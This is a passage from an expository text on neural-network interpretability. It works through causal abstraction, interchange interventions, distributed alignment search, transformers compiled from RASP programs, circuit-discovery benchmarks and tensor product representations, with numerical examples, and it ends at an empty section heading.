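Geiger, Harding and Icard use an algorithm for a task that psychologists have given to infants and animals. The input consists of two pairs of objects. The answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does, and False if only one does. With each object coded as 0 or 1, the algorithm is:

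```
B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0
B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0
C  = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0
```

On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so C is 0, or False. An intervention that sets B1 to 0 changes C to 1.

Now let L be a low-level model, such as a network, and H a high-level one, such as this algorithm. Two translations connect them. The function τ converts a complete set of values in L into values for the variables of H, and ω converts interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an *exact transformation* of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

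τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, we must get the same values as if we had translated the intervention first and run the algorithm with it.

*Constructive abstraction* adds a condition similar to Chalmers's requirement of separate regions. Each variable of H has a group of variables in L, the groups don't overlap, and the value of each high-level variable depends only on its group. Variables of L that belong to no group are left out of the description. The *alignment map* consists of the choice of groups and the functions that convert their values to those of the high-level variables.

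### A worked example

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small, hand-built network that implements the algorithm above. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. ReLU, the function from the first section, turns negative numbers into zero.

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)        k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)        k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)        k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2)
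h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)        k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99 k3 − 0.99 k4)
```

The answer is True if y is 0 and False if y is greater than 0. At most one of h1 and h2 can be positive, so their sum is the size of the difference between x1 and x2. Call it p, and let q be the corresponding difference between x3 and x4. Then k1 + k2 is the difference between p and q, and the last line amounts to

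y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99 (p + q))

If both pairs match, y is 0. If only one does, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If neither does, the expression in brackets is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. The minus signs in front of 0.99 are necessary because with plus signs two unequal pairs would give 1.98 and the wrong answer.

In the alignment map, each A corresponds to one input. B1 corresponds to {h1, h2} and B2 to {h3, h4}, and each is 1 when its two units have equal values. C corresponds to y and is 1 when y is 0. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

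To test the map, we run the network on a *base* input, (1, 1, 0, 1), and on a *source* input, (0, 1, 0, 0). We then run the base input again with h1 and h2 set to their values from the source run.

| Run | h1 to h4 | k1 to k4 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | False |
| Source (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | False |
| Base, with h1 and h2 from the source | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | True |

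The algorithm makes the same prediction. B1 is 0 on the source input and B2 is 0 on the base input, both because 0 and 1 differ. With both at 0, C is 1. Neither original run gave True, so the edit can't have worked by copying the source run's answer. The network combined the source's result for one pair with the base's result for the other.

This kind of swap is called an *interchange intervention*, or activation patching. It inserts values that the network itself produces, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess which numbers represent "different".

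*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contains the original version of this example, which uses three shapes instead of 0 and 1. The paper breaks the move from network to algorithm into three simplifications. The first drops the units that correspond to nothing in the algorithm, here k1 to k4. The second merges h1 and h2 into one variable. The third merges the values (0, 1) and (1, 0) into "different", although the network's state still records which of the two inputs was larger.

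### Interchange-intervention accuracy

One successful swap could be luck. *Interchange-intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = number of swaps with matching answers ÷ number of swaps tested

The small network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of base and source for B1. All of them match, so the IIA is 100%.

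A wrong alignment map scores lower, but its score can still look high. Suppose a researcher thinks that h1 alone stands for B1 and swaps only that unit. With the base and source above, h1 is 0 in both runs, so the swap changes nothing and the answer stays False when it should become True. Yet over all 256 combinations, the network gives the predicted answer 176 times, or 69%. Swapping a unit that had no effect would score 50%, because B1 has the same value in the base and the source half the time. An IIA of 69% is therefore much weaker evidence for the alignment than it appears, and any score needs to be compared with what an ineffective swap would achieve.

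Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that if the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. The behavioural tests in the previous section are therefore a special case of interchange interventions, covering only the states that the network reaches without intervention. Other interchange interventions add states that mix two runs. If a network has nothing corresponding to B1, there is no particular reason to expect it to behave as the algorithm predicts in those states.

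### When variables share units

In the hand-built network, each variable had its own units. Training rarely produces anything so tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "x1 and x2":

```
h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2
h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2
o  = h1 + h2 − 1.8
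```

The answer is True if o is greater than 0, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The algorithm has two variables, V1 and V2, one for each input, and returns True if both are true. But each hidden unit depends on both inputs. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden state is the input in a coordinate system rotated by 20°.

If we swap V1 from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1), the algorithm outputs True, because V1 is true in the source and V2 is true in the base. The network's hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Replacing the base's h1 with the source's value of 0.60 gives o = 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs False. At the level of individual units, then, the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

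Now undo the tilt by defining new coordinates:

```
r1 = 0.94 h1 + 0.34 h2
r2 = −0.34 h1 + 0.94 h2
```

In these coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing r1 in the base with its value from the source gives (1, 1). This corresponds to the hidden state (0.60, 1.28), for which o is 0.08, which counts as True. The first test failed only because the researcher used the wrong axes.

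This is also a kind of answer to Chalmers's question about overlap. The variables r1 and r2 are each spread over both units, so they don't occupy separate regions. But each can still change while the other stays the same, and Chalmers wanted separate regions in order to get this independence.

### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, the hidden state may have thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds one by gradient descent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks. Before it starts, a researcher has to propose an algorithm, pick a layer, and decide how many dimensions each of the algorithm's variables gets. The search then repeats these steps:

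1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both hidden states with the current rotation matrix, R.
2. In the rotated base state, replace the dimensions that belong to the chosen variable with those from the source.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
4. Perform the same swap in the algorithm, and adjust R so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's.

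If V is the set of dimensions that belong to the variable, the edited hidden state is

h_new = R⁻¹ (R·h_base outside V + R·h_source inside V)

and the training objective is to minimise, over all pairs of base b and source s in the training set,

Σ Loss(network's output on b after the swap from s, algorithm's output on b after the swap from s)

The loss is a cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the predicted answer a low probability. With several variables, the method can take each from a different source. The search learns only where to make the edit and never changes the network's weights, so it can't teach the network the algorithm.

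R is an orthogonal matrix, so it preserves lengths and angles. It can rotate the hidden state, but it can't transform it nonlinearly, and it can't compute whether two inputs are equal if the network hasn't already done so. Mathematically, any invertible, differentiable function could replace the rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS in this more general form, with a subspace for each variable and one more for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

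Before DAS, researchers had to test groups of units one after another, which becomes impossible for large layers and would have missed the tilted network. DAS still required some searching by hand, because researchers had to guess the number of dimensions for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) let the search learn this number too, by giving each dimension a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it comes from the source.

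*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy of proposing an algorithm and then looking for it "what-then-where". DAS does not suggest the algorithm. A low IIA is as ambiguous as any other failed edit, and it may also mean that the search got stuck. A high IIA is more informative, but it comes from the best alignment map the optimiser could find, and DAS can also produce above-chance IIA in very large untrained networks. Running the same search on an untrained network is therefore a useful control.

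### Carving the same system differently

A rotation is a mild example of what Geiger, Harding and Icard call a *translation*. A translation describes a system in new variables without losing information, because each complete set of old values corresponds to exactly one set of new values. They propose that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. For the tilted network, this means rotating first and then matching r1 to V1 and r2 to V2.

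Translations can also be much stranger than rotations. Consider another circuit for the task with two pairs:

```
D1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0
D2 = the correct answer, computed directly from A1, A2, A3 and A4
C  = D2
```

D1 has no influence on the output, which D2 computes in one step. Nothing in the circuit obviously corresponds to B2, the comparison of the second pair, but B2 can be defined from D1 and D2. Let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 = D2 and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, as in the original algorithm. This works for every input, and D1 and D2 can always be recovered from B1 and B2, so the translation is legitimate.

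In the original algorithm, setting B1 to 0 on this input changes the answer to True. In the new circuit, overwriting D1 with 0 doesn't change the answer, because the output doesn't depend on D1. But in the translated description, "set B1 to 0" means fixing D1 at 0 and also replacing the mechanism of D2 with one that gives 1 when A3 and A4 differ. They differ on this input, so D2 becomes 1 and the answer becomes True, as in the original algorithm.

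Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that this circuit runs the original algorithm, because the translation gives complete control over the circuit in the algorithm's terms. They understand why many people would deny this, but on their view that intuition concerns which descriptions make good explanations, and implementation by itself doesn't guarantee a good one. This concession matters a great deal for Marcus's question, because the comparison of A3 with A4 was supposed to be found inside the circuit, and here the person who intervenes has to supply it through the replacement mechanism. By contrast, replacing r1 in the tilted network requires only a number that the network itself computed on another input.

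### Which maps, which interventions, which inputs

The definition is only as strict as the translations it permits. Geiger, Harding and Icard put no limit on them, and they acknowledge a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues showing that, under mild conditions, a network then counts as implementing any algorithm for the task it solves. In practice, most researchers allow only linear maps such as rotations, because information that a linear map can extract is also easy for later layers to use. But this assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, which can be wrong. Some small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, store a sequence by encoding each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's magnitude. No rotation separates such a sequence into one variable per position.

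The choice of interventions matters even in the hand-built network. No input makes h1 and h2 both equal to 1, but a researcher could set them to 1 by hand. Because the two units are then equal, a literal reading of the alignment map gives B1 the value 1, for "same". The rest of the network adds them, as if the pair differed by 2. If the second pair matches, y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the answer is False, but the algorithm predicts True. Constructive abstraction avoids this failure by leaving the map undefined for states that no input produces. That seems reasonable, but an interchange intervention in a trained network can itself combine parts of two runs into a hidden state unlike any the network normally reaches. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* is about this problem. It is not obvious whether the network's response to such a state is evidence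 about its normal computation.

An abstraction also holds only for a particular set of inputs. The small network was built for 0 and 1, but it works for many other numbers. For example, it correctly gives True for (3, 4, 2, 7), where neither pair matches. By the formula for y, its answer is wrong when neither pair matches and one difference is more than 199 times the other, as with (0, 1, 0, 200), where y is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01. A perfect IIA on the original 16 inputs would not reveal this limit.

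Trained networks usually fall short of 100%, so a definition must also cover approximate matches. IIA is an average, so a few complete failures among thousands of successes barely lower it. Other definitions of approximate abstraction use the largest discrepancy instead. Geiger, Harding and Icard raise a further difficulty. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, so strictly speaking the network implements that algorithm and isn't making a mistake. We can say that it *misrepresents* the pair as equal only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, which fits less well. The simpler algorithm may well be the better explanation, but the definition of abstraction gives no grounds for choosing it.

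Lorenz and Tull (2026) write in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that there is no consensus on which of several related definitions of implementation suits which situation. They propose a stricter definition that requires each mechanism of the algorithm, not just the outcome of each intervention, to correspond to a specific arrangement of mechanisms in the low-level system. It is not yet known how often networks that pass the usual tests would satisfy this definition.

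## Networks built from known programs

Testing a method for finding programs inside networks is hard when nobody knows which program, if any, a trained network runs. Some researchers have therefore started with a known program and calculated weights that carry it out.

Such a construction proves that an architecture can run the program. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already granted that networks in general can do this, but a compiled transformer also shows what variables and bindings could look like in its hidden states. The construction doesn't prove that training would find those weights. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) stresses that its work is about computability, not learnability.

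### RASP and Tracr

RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Each RASP variable is a sequence with one value per token position. An *elementwise* operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as a feedforward block does. Two other operations together move information between positions, as an attention head does. *Select* marks the pairs of positions that satisfy a condition, and *aggregate* then averages, for each position, the values at the positions paired with it.

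Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The second line marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. On the input "xacx", the variables take these values:

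| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr works out which variables depend on which, and which values each can take given the vocabulary and the maximum input length. It then translates each operation into a feedforward block or an attention head, arranges these in layers, and gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream. For this program the stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including a constant 1, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The compiled network has four blocks:

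1. The first attention block does nothing. It is there only because the architecture has to start with one.
2. The first feedforward block reads the token and writes 1 or 0 to is_x.
3. The second attention block gives equal weight to the current position and all earlier ones, averages is_x over them, and writes the result to frac_prevs. At position 3, this is (1 + 0 + 0) / 3.
4. The second feedforward block does nothing.

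If an interchange intervention on this network changes is_x at position 2 from 0 to 1 after the first feedforward block, frac_prevs becomes 2/3 at position 3 and 3/4 at position 4, as it would in the program.

However, a network compiled from a program isn't necessarily symbolic throughout. When a variable's values are a fixed set of categories, Tracr builds the feedforward block as a lookup table. *TracrBench* (2024), which used language models to write RASP programs, gives the example of a prime-number test whose only RASP operation applies an ordinary Python function to each token. The function can run on any number, but a table compiled from it would contain answers only for numbers in the vocabulary. So knowing the source program isn't enough to tell whether the network has general rules.

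### The Swap task

Smolensky and colleagues built a transformer for a task that depends much more on binding. Given one example of a pattern, the network must apply it to new material. If the example turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)", the network should convert other passive sentences the same way, using the template "x was V by y" → V(y, x), where x and y can be strings of any length.

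Knowledge of English could help with that version, so their main case study, called Swap, uses arbitrary symbols and the template "x V y" → "y V x". A typical prompt joins four parts into one string:

| Part | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Example question | Q B C V D E |
| Example answer | A D E V B C |
| New question | Q F G V J K L |
| New answer, for the network to complete | A |

Q and A mark where questions and answers begin. In the example, B C and D E swap places around V, so the correct continuation is J K L V F G. The three-line swap program in the first section exchanged two single values, but here the network must also find where each value begins and ends.

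Smolensky and colleagues wrote their program in PSL (Production System Language). Production systems are a classic form of symbolic AI in which a program is a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. In PSL, every token position has its own set of variables. They include its symbol, its region (such as "new question") and its field, which is the part of the template that the symbol belongs to. The first group of rules parses the prompt. For example, a symbol that occurs in both questions must be a fixed part of the template, because the contents of the slots change. After parsing, the end of the prompt looks like this:

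| Position | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | Q | F | G | V | J | K | L | A |
| Field | FQ | F1 | F1 | FV | F2 | F2 | F2 | FA |
| Starts a field | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

A second group of rules writes the answer. Suppose the network has just produced J at position 21. The rule for continuing a string is, in simplified form:

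```
condition: previous_symbol[n] = symbol[N]
           previous_region[n] = new question
           starts_field[n]    = no
action:    symbol[N] := symbol[n]
           field[N]  := field[n]
```

N is the position to update, here 21, and n is a position with the information for the update. Only position 18 meets the condition, because it follows a J in the new question and doesn't start a field. The rule copies position 18's K into the state of position 21, which becomes the starting state of position 22. An induction head does much the same.

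After L, the string is complete and this rule no longer applies. Another rule finds that FV comes after F2 in the example's answer. A third finds where FV starts in the new question and copies the V from there. These two rules go beyond what an induction head does because they match roles in the template instead of particular symbols.

Two compilers turn the rules into a network. The first translates PSL into QKVL, a language that describes attention symbolically. An attention head compares a *query* from the receiving position with a *key* from each position it can read, and copies a *value* vector from the positions where the key matches the query. In QKVL, the queries and keys therefore encode a rule's condition, and the value vectors encode its action. The second compiler converts these instructions into weight matrices, with one layer per rule.

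### Variables, values and bindings in the compiled network

At each position, the network's vector consists of blocks of units called *registers*, one for each PSL variable. The default version has 41 registers of 96 units each, or 3,936 units in all. Each value a variable can take has its own unit in that variable's register. To bind the variable to a value, the network sets that value's unit to 1 and the rest of the register to 0. If the field register had only three units, for F1, FV and F2, then (0, 0, 1) would bind the field to F2.

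To check a condition, the network counts the registers on which query and key agree and divides by the number of registers that the query specifies. The simplified rule above specifies three, so a complete match scores 3/3 and a near miss 2/3. Only a score of 1 counts as a match. To write a new value, the network adds twice that value to the old contents of the register and keeps only the largest entry. Changing F1 to F2 looks like this:

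(1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 2) → (0, 0, 1)

The weights encode the operations. To copy one register to another, the compiler inserts an identity matrix, which copies all 96 values in the same way. Marcus's networks failed to learn this kind of general copying.

The template's variables, x and y, have no registers of their own. The string J K L is bound to the second slot through three positions that share the field F2 and the region "new question". The network handles this binding perfectly, but a researcher who searched for a single vector containing the whole string would find none. The values don't need their own units either. Smolensky and colleagues show that their analysis also covers codes that spread every variable over all the units, because both kinds of code are tensor product representations.

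They also trained three small transformers from scratch on tasks of this type. The table compares these with the compiled network, which they tested on 1,000 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Compiled network | Trained transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | 100% | 86% to 99.97% |
| Strings of seven symbols | 100% | 63% to 71% |
| Templates with seven slots | 100% | 18% to 33% |
| Unfamiliar symbols | 100% | Less than 1% |

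The "unfamiliar" symbols had appeared in training only in prompts to repeat a single symbol. The trained networks had evidently not learned to copy arbitrary values, even though a closely related architecture can do so. These were small models from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about current language models.

The compiled network also differs from a standard transformer in ways that make the construction easier. It has no feedforward blocks, and each attention step reads from exactly one position. During generation, it passes its full state from one position to the next, while a standard transformer passes on only the chosen token. One parsing rule requires looking ahead in the prompt, which most language models can't do. Smolensky and colleagues prove that PSL can express any computable function, but the proof relies on repeating a group of layers until the computation finishes,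 whereas standard transformers have a fixed number of layers per token.

### Test cases with a known answer

Compiled networks are also useful for checking interpretability methods, because the program each network implements is known. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses two RASP programs that detect an "a" followed directly by a "b". One checks for the pair with a single joint rule. The other checks separately whether the previous letter is "a" and whether the current one is "b", then combines the results. The compiled networks give the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 sequences of one to four letters from this two-letter alphabet, so any method that tells them apart must be using their internals.

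*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to measures of causal abstraction. One of its test systems pairs a transformer that ranks three tokens with the symbolic program it was compiled from. Because the two match exactly, any measure that gives the pair a low score is flawed.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover a Tracr transformer's RASP source code from its weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. But an equivalent program may describe a different mechanism from the one the network uses, as the two "ab" detectors show.

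Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. Most compiled weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks are thought to rely on *superposition*, storing more features than there are dimensions by letting the features overlap. A method could succeed on Tracr networks just by identifying which weights aren't zero. Lindner and colleagues therefore call success on compiled models a minimum bar for a method rather than full validation.

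### Making the networks more realistic

Lindner and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained a single matrix to do the compression. The program that counts "x" tokens worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. The compressed network dropped the features for irrelevant letters, and some of the remaining features overlapped.

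The result was less clear for a sorting program, which finds each number's place in the sorted list by counting how many numbers are smaller, then moves it there. After compression the network still sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The original had used a separate unit for each possible place, while the compressed version seemed to use a single number. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the compiler's labels no longer described the network exactly. The network may still have used the same algorithm, however. A different encoding of the same variable requires a different alignment map, and an interchange intervention with the new map could test whether the network still followed the original sorting steps.

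Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new networks to follow the compiled ones. They began with *interchange intervention training*, which adjusts a network's weights until interventions on it have the same effects as interventions on the program. (DAS uses a similar objective but leaves the weights alone.) This wasn't sufficient, because components with no counterpart in the program could still do part of the work. Their *strict* version adds another loss:

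Σ Loss(correct answer for base b, network's output on b after swapping an unmatched component from source s)

The loss is small only if swapping components that match no part of the program leaves the answer correct. All 16 networks in the main evaluation reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out inputs, and swapping unmatched components never changed their answers on those inputs. Their weights were distributed much like those of normally trained networks. The full benchmark has 86 networks, 85 of them built from RASP programs.

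Even so, the known answer depends on the intervention. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the output of components outside the circuit with its average, the networks' answers stayed the same, but setting that output to zero affected them. Strict training allows these components to contribute a constant that later layers may rely on. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though researchers widely regard setting outputs to zero as an unreliable test.

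### How well current methods find the circuits

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) tests seven methods for identifying which connections between components belong to a network's circuit, using 16 networks built from known programs. The results depend heavily on the choice of score. On a common measure, roughly the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, the paper's two new methods had median scores of 0.946 and 0.950.

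Even with these nearly perfect scores, false connections near the top of a ranking can outnumber the true ones, because a typical circuit contained only 5.7% of a network's connections. Tan and colleagues therefore also limited each method to a circuit no larger than the true one. The table gives median precision (the share of chosen connections that were correct) and median recall (the share of correct connections that the method found). The last column is a separate score for how well circuits of various sizes preserved the network's behaviour, where higher is better.

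| Method | How it chooses | Precision | Recall | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Intervenes on connections | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| EAP | Estimates effects from gradients | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| EAP-IG | Averages gradients over several points | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Graph Circuit Learning (new) | Learns from other networks' known circuits | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Adapted PGExplainer (new) | Learns to score connections from the weights | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
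| Subnetwork Probing, connections | Learns which connections to keep | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Subnetwork Probing, components | Learns which components to keep | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

In a network with 262 connections, the median in this test, a typical circuit would have about 15. With a recall of 0.56, ACDC would find around eight of them. ACDC and the connection version of Subnetwork Probing preserved behaviour almost equally well, but only half of the connections that Subnetwork Probing chose were correct. A circuit can therefore reproduce a network's behaviour without being the circuit that its makers built in.

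Some of the errors may come from the benchmark. Strict training intervenes on whole components, not on the connections between them, so a network might use its connections somewhat differently from the official circuit. The benchmark is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of its networks because they had the same circuits as eight others. When they tried to add 30 new programs, 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour. Only eight of the programs were usable, of which seven went into the set for training and tuning the methods and one into the test set.

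InterpBench labels components, so it doesn't test whether a method can find a variable that shares a component with others. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods for finding such variables across several tasks and language models. DAS did best. Sparse autoencoders, which split a hidden state into many features with only a few active at once, produced features no better than individual units. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods brought substantial further gains in a later competition on the same benchmark. But most language models have no known program, so the score for finding variables depends on whether interventions change behaviour as expected. It doesn't show whether a different set of variables would have done equally well.

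*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes a continuing concern that results on synthetic networks may not carry over to naturally trained ones. One way to reduce this gap is to train a known program into a real language model. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) did this with three RASP algorithms and could then read the programs' variables from part of the model's residual stream. The model also did better than their baseline on inputs unlike its training data. This shows that a language model can acquire such variables through training, although this training was designed to produce them.

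Without that guidance, a network may learn a program that no one would have written. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) found that the attention patterns of a transformer trained to reverse strings only partly matched those of the RASP program for the task. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They often recovered simple RASP programs from small trained transformers that worked on longer inputs than they were trained on.

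## Replacing a network's vectors with a symbolic formula

The registers of the compiled Swap network form a tensor product representation (TPR) because Smolensky and colleagues designed them that way. McCoy and colleagues propose that networks also learn to form TPRs through ordinary training. To test this, they write a formula that builds a TPR from the network's input, replace the network's vectors with the formula's, and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

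### Binding and unbinding with numbers

A TPR describes a structure as a set of *fillers*, its elements, each paired with a *role*, the position it occupies. For the two-letter list Q M, suppose the vectors are:

```
Q = (2, 1)     first  = (1, 0)
M = (1, 3)     second = (1, 1)
```

To bind a letter to a position, we multiply every entry of the letter's vector by every entry of the position's vector. This operation, the tensor product (written ⊗), gives a grid with one row per filler entry and one column per role entry. Adding the grids gives the code for the whole list:

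```
Q ⊗ first = | 2  0 |     M ⊗ second = | 1  1 |     Q M = | 3  1 |
            | 1  0 |                  | 3  3 |           | 4  3 |

M ⊗ first = | 1  0 |     Q ⊗ second = | 2  2 |     M Q = | 3  2 |
            | 3  0 |                  | 1  1 |           | 4  1 |
```

Both lists have (3, 4) in the first column, which is the sum of the two letter vectors. This sum caused the binding problem in the first section. The second columns differ, so a later layer can distinguish the lists.

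To recover the letter in first position, we need a vector that gives 1 when multiplied with *first* and 0 when multiplied with *second*. The vector (1, −1) does this. Applying it to each row of Q M gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, and (2, 1) is the vector for Q. Applying it to M Q gives (1, 3), the vector for M. This *unbinding* is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Unbinding returns the same vector for Q whichever position Q was in, so a TPR avoids Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that "Mary as subject" and "Mary as object" would be unrelated features.

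The full formula for an encoding E, with fillers f and roles r, is

E = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

W is a matrix that turns the grid into a vector of the right length, and b is a constant vector. In the experiments with lists of letters, fillers and roles have 20 entries each, so W compresses 400 numbers into the 64 of the network's hidden state. W can also rotate and stretch the code, so the individual numbers in E need not show any pattern. But the formula still imposes strict constraints. If the roles are positions counted from the left, for example, the encodings must satisfy

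E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z)

and most ways of assigning vectors to lists would violate this.

### The DISCOVER method

McCoy and colleagues explain their method, DISCOVER, with recurrent networks trained to reverse lists of one to six letters. An encoder reads the letters one at a time and compresses the list into a single vector, from which a decoder writes the reversed list. The analysis has five steps:

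1. Record the trained encoder's vector for each list.
2. Choose a *role scheme*, a rule that assigns a role to every letter.
3. Fit the formula by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until its vectors are as close as possible to the recorded ones.
4. Feed the formula's vectors to the original decoder, without further training.
5. Count the lists for which the decoder's whole output is correct.

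Step 3 minimises the squared distance between vectors without using the decoder's answers, so the count in step 5 tests the formula on something the fit did not optimise. DAS, by contrast, learns from the network's outputs after each swap.

The table shows five role schemes for the list Q M Z C. In the bidirectional scheme, a letter's role is the number of letters to its left and the number to its right. In the neighbour scheme, known in the literature as Wickelroles, a letter's role is the letters on either side of it, with # for the edge of the list.

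| Role scheme | Roles of Q, M, Z and C | Roles needed for all lists |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first, second, third, fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth-to-last, third-to-last, second-to-last, last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 0) | 21 |
| Neighbours | #_M, Q_Z, M_C, Z_# | 729 |
| Bag of words | the same role for every letter | 1 |

McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks to reverse lists. With bidirectional roles, the formula gave correct outputs for at least 99.98% of the test lists for every network. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well and left-to-right roles did badly, which makes sense because the output starts with the list's last letter. The bag-of-words formula, which ignores order, also did badly.

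### Earlier versions

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method, using recurrent networks that processed lists of digits. Each number in the table is the share of outputs that were correct when the formula's vectors replaced the network's own, averaged over five networks.

| Task, with the output for 3, 4, 0 | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Bag of words |
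|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: 3, 4, 0 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reverse: 0, 4, 3 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Interleave: 3, 0, 4 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Sort: 0, 3, 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The result of sorting doesn't depend on the order of the input, and the sorting networks had apparently discarded most of that order. So the method can also show that a network has learned little structure. This seemed to be true of four sentence encoders from that period, which a bag of words approximated almost as well as any other scheme did.

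No role scheme fitted a network that read and wrote its lists in both directions. Such a failure is hard to interpret because the network might use roles that nobody has tried, a code that is not a tensor product representation, or no consistent code. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) addressed the first possibility by training a second network to assign roles from a set of up to 50.

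One test used a recurrent network that had learned SCAN, an artificial language of commands in which, for example, "jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping. Researchers replaced the network's vectors with vectors from a formula whose roles were learned rather than supplied by people in advance. The outputs were correct 94.83% of the time, while no role scheme designed by hand exceeded 44%. The researchers could also work out what many of the learned roles did. For instance, one appeared only with the word "and", and another only in commands that contained "after". They wrote rules for assigning the roles, and these matched the learned assignment on 98.7% of test commands.

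### More architectures and larger models

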